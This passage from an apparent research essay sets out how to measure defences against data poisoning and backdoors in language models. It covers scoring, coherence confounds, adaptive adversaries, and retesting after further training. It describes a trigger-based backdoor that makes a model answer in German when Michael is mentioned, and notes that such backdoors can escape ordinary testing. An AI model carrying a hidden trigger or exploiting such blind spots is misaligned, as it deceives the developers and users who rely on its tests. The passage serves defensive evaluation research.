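A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% scores 0.2. This scoring makes it easier to compare common behaviours with rare ones. It doesn't change the figure for harm prevented on a single behaviour, because the ordinary result and the method's result have the same denominator, which cancels out. It can change the figure if researchers average several behaviours first. Either way, they should publish the separate figures, since a method that prevents nearly all abusive answers but hardly any deception could still have a respectable average.

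Damage to a model's abilities can distort these figures. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers before measuring misbehaviour, so their misalignment figures describe only the coherent ones. In one model, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning. A method that made a model incoherent could appear to prevent harm, so researchers should also track coherence, refusals and general ability. EMERGE flags any model whose misbehaviour rises while its general ability falls by more than five points.

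### Rare facts, informed adversaries and later training

An average skill score can hide the loss of rare knowledge. If 98% of the skill a model gains comes from common material and 2% from rare facts, a method that discards every rare fact still retains 98% of the benefit. To detect this, researchers could plant true but unusual facts that appear exactly as often as the poisoned claims, and report the benefit retained for those facts separately. A method that only favours common material would score poorly on these facts.

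The adversary in the test should know how the method works, including what the filter looks for and which examples are in the trusted set. Otherwise, a high score may only mean that the attack was out of date. Abad and colleagues found that none of the five attacks most often used to test backdoor defences was newer than 2021. Researchers should report how much harm the method prevented under the strongest attack they found, and how much effort they put into finding that attack.

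They should also test the model again after further training, because developers often fine-tune a model several times. In most runs where Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of Gemma 3 4B, the model learned the backdoor behavior, answering in German, and then lost it later in the same training. A single test could have missed the backdoor or made it look permanent, depending on when it was run. Harm can also survive further training, as Dubiński and colleagues found when slight conditional misalignment remained after training on good conversations, and also after training on a different set of harmless data. The retest should also measure the skill, since later training can erase that too.

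All this takes many training runs. With five doses of poison and five seeds, researchers would need 25 ordinary runs on the mixture, 25 with the method and 25 on the poisoned data alone. They would also need five ordinary runs and five with the method on the sound data, for a total of 85 runs per attack. That is practical for fine-tuning small models but not for pretraining large ones, where researchers would have to use fewer doses or smaller models.

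### What no measure can supply

The two numbers depend on someone deciding which data is sound and which effects are harmful. If that person swapped the labels in the worked example, the method's scores would change from 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.1 and 0.2, even though the model would be the same. Researchers can stipulate the answers for an invented drug, but not for state media, disputed science or a respected old book that gives a model a 19th-century persona. People have to decide what a model should learn from such sources, and a measurement can only show whether training had the result they chose.

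A measure also cannot give assurance about behaviours that nobody thought to test. Domingues and colleagues say that their eight behaviours are not meant to cover every kind of misalignment. Asking more questions gives more assurance only about the kinds of prompt that the questions represent. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 randomly chosen prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident that the true rate for prompts of that kind is below about 1%. But a researcher could ask the model with the German backdoor any number of ordinary questions and see nothing wrong, as long as no question mentioned Michael.
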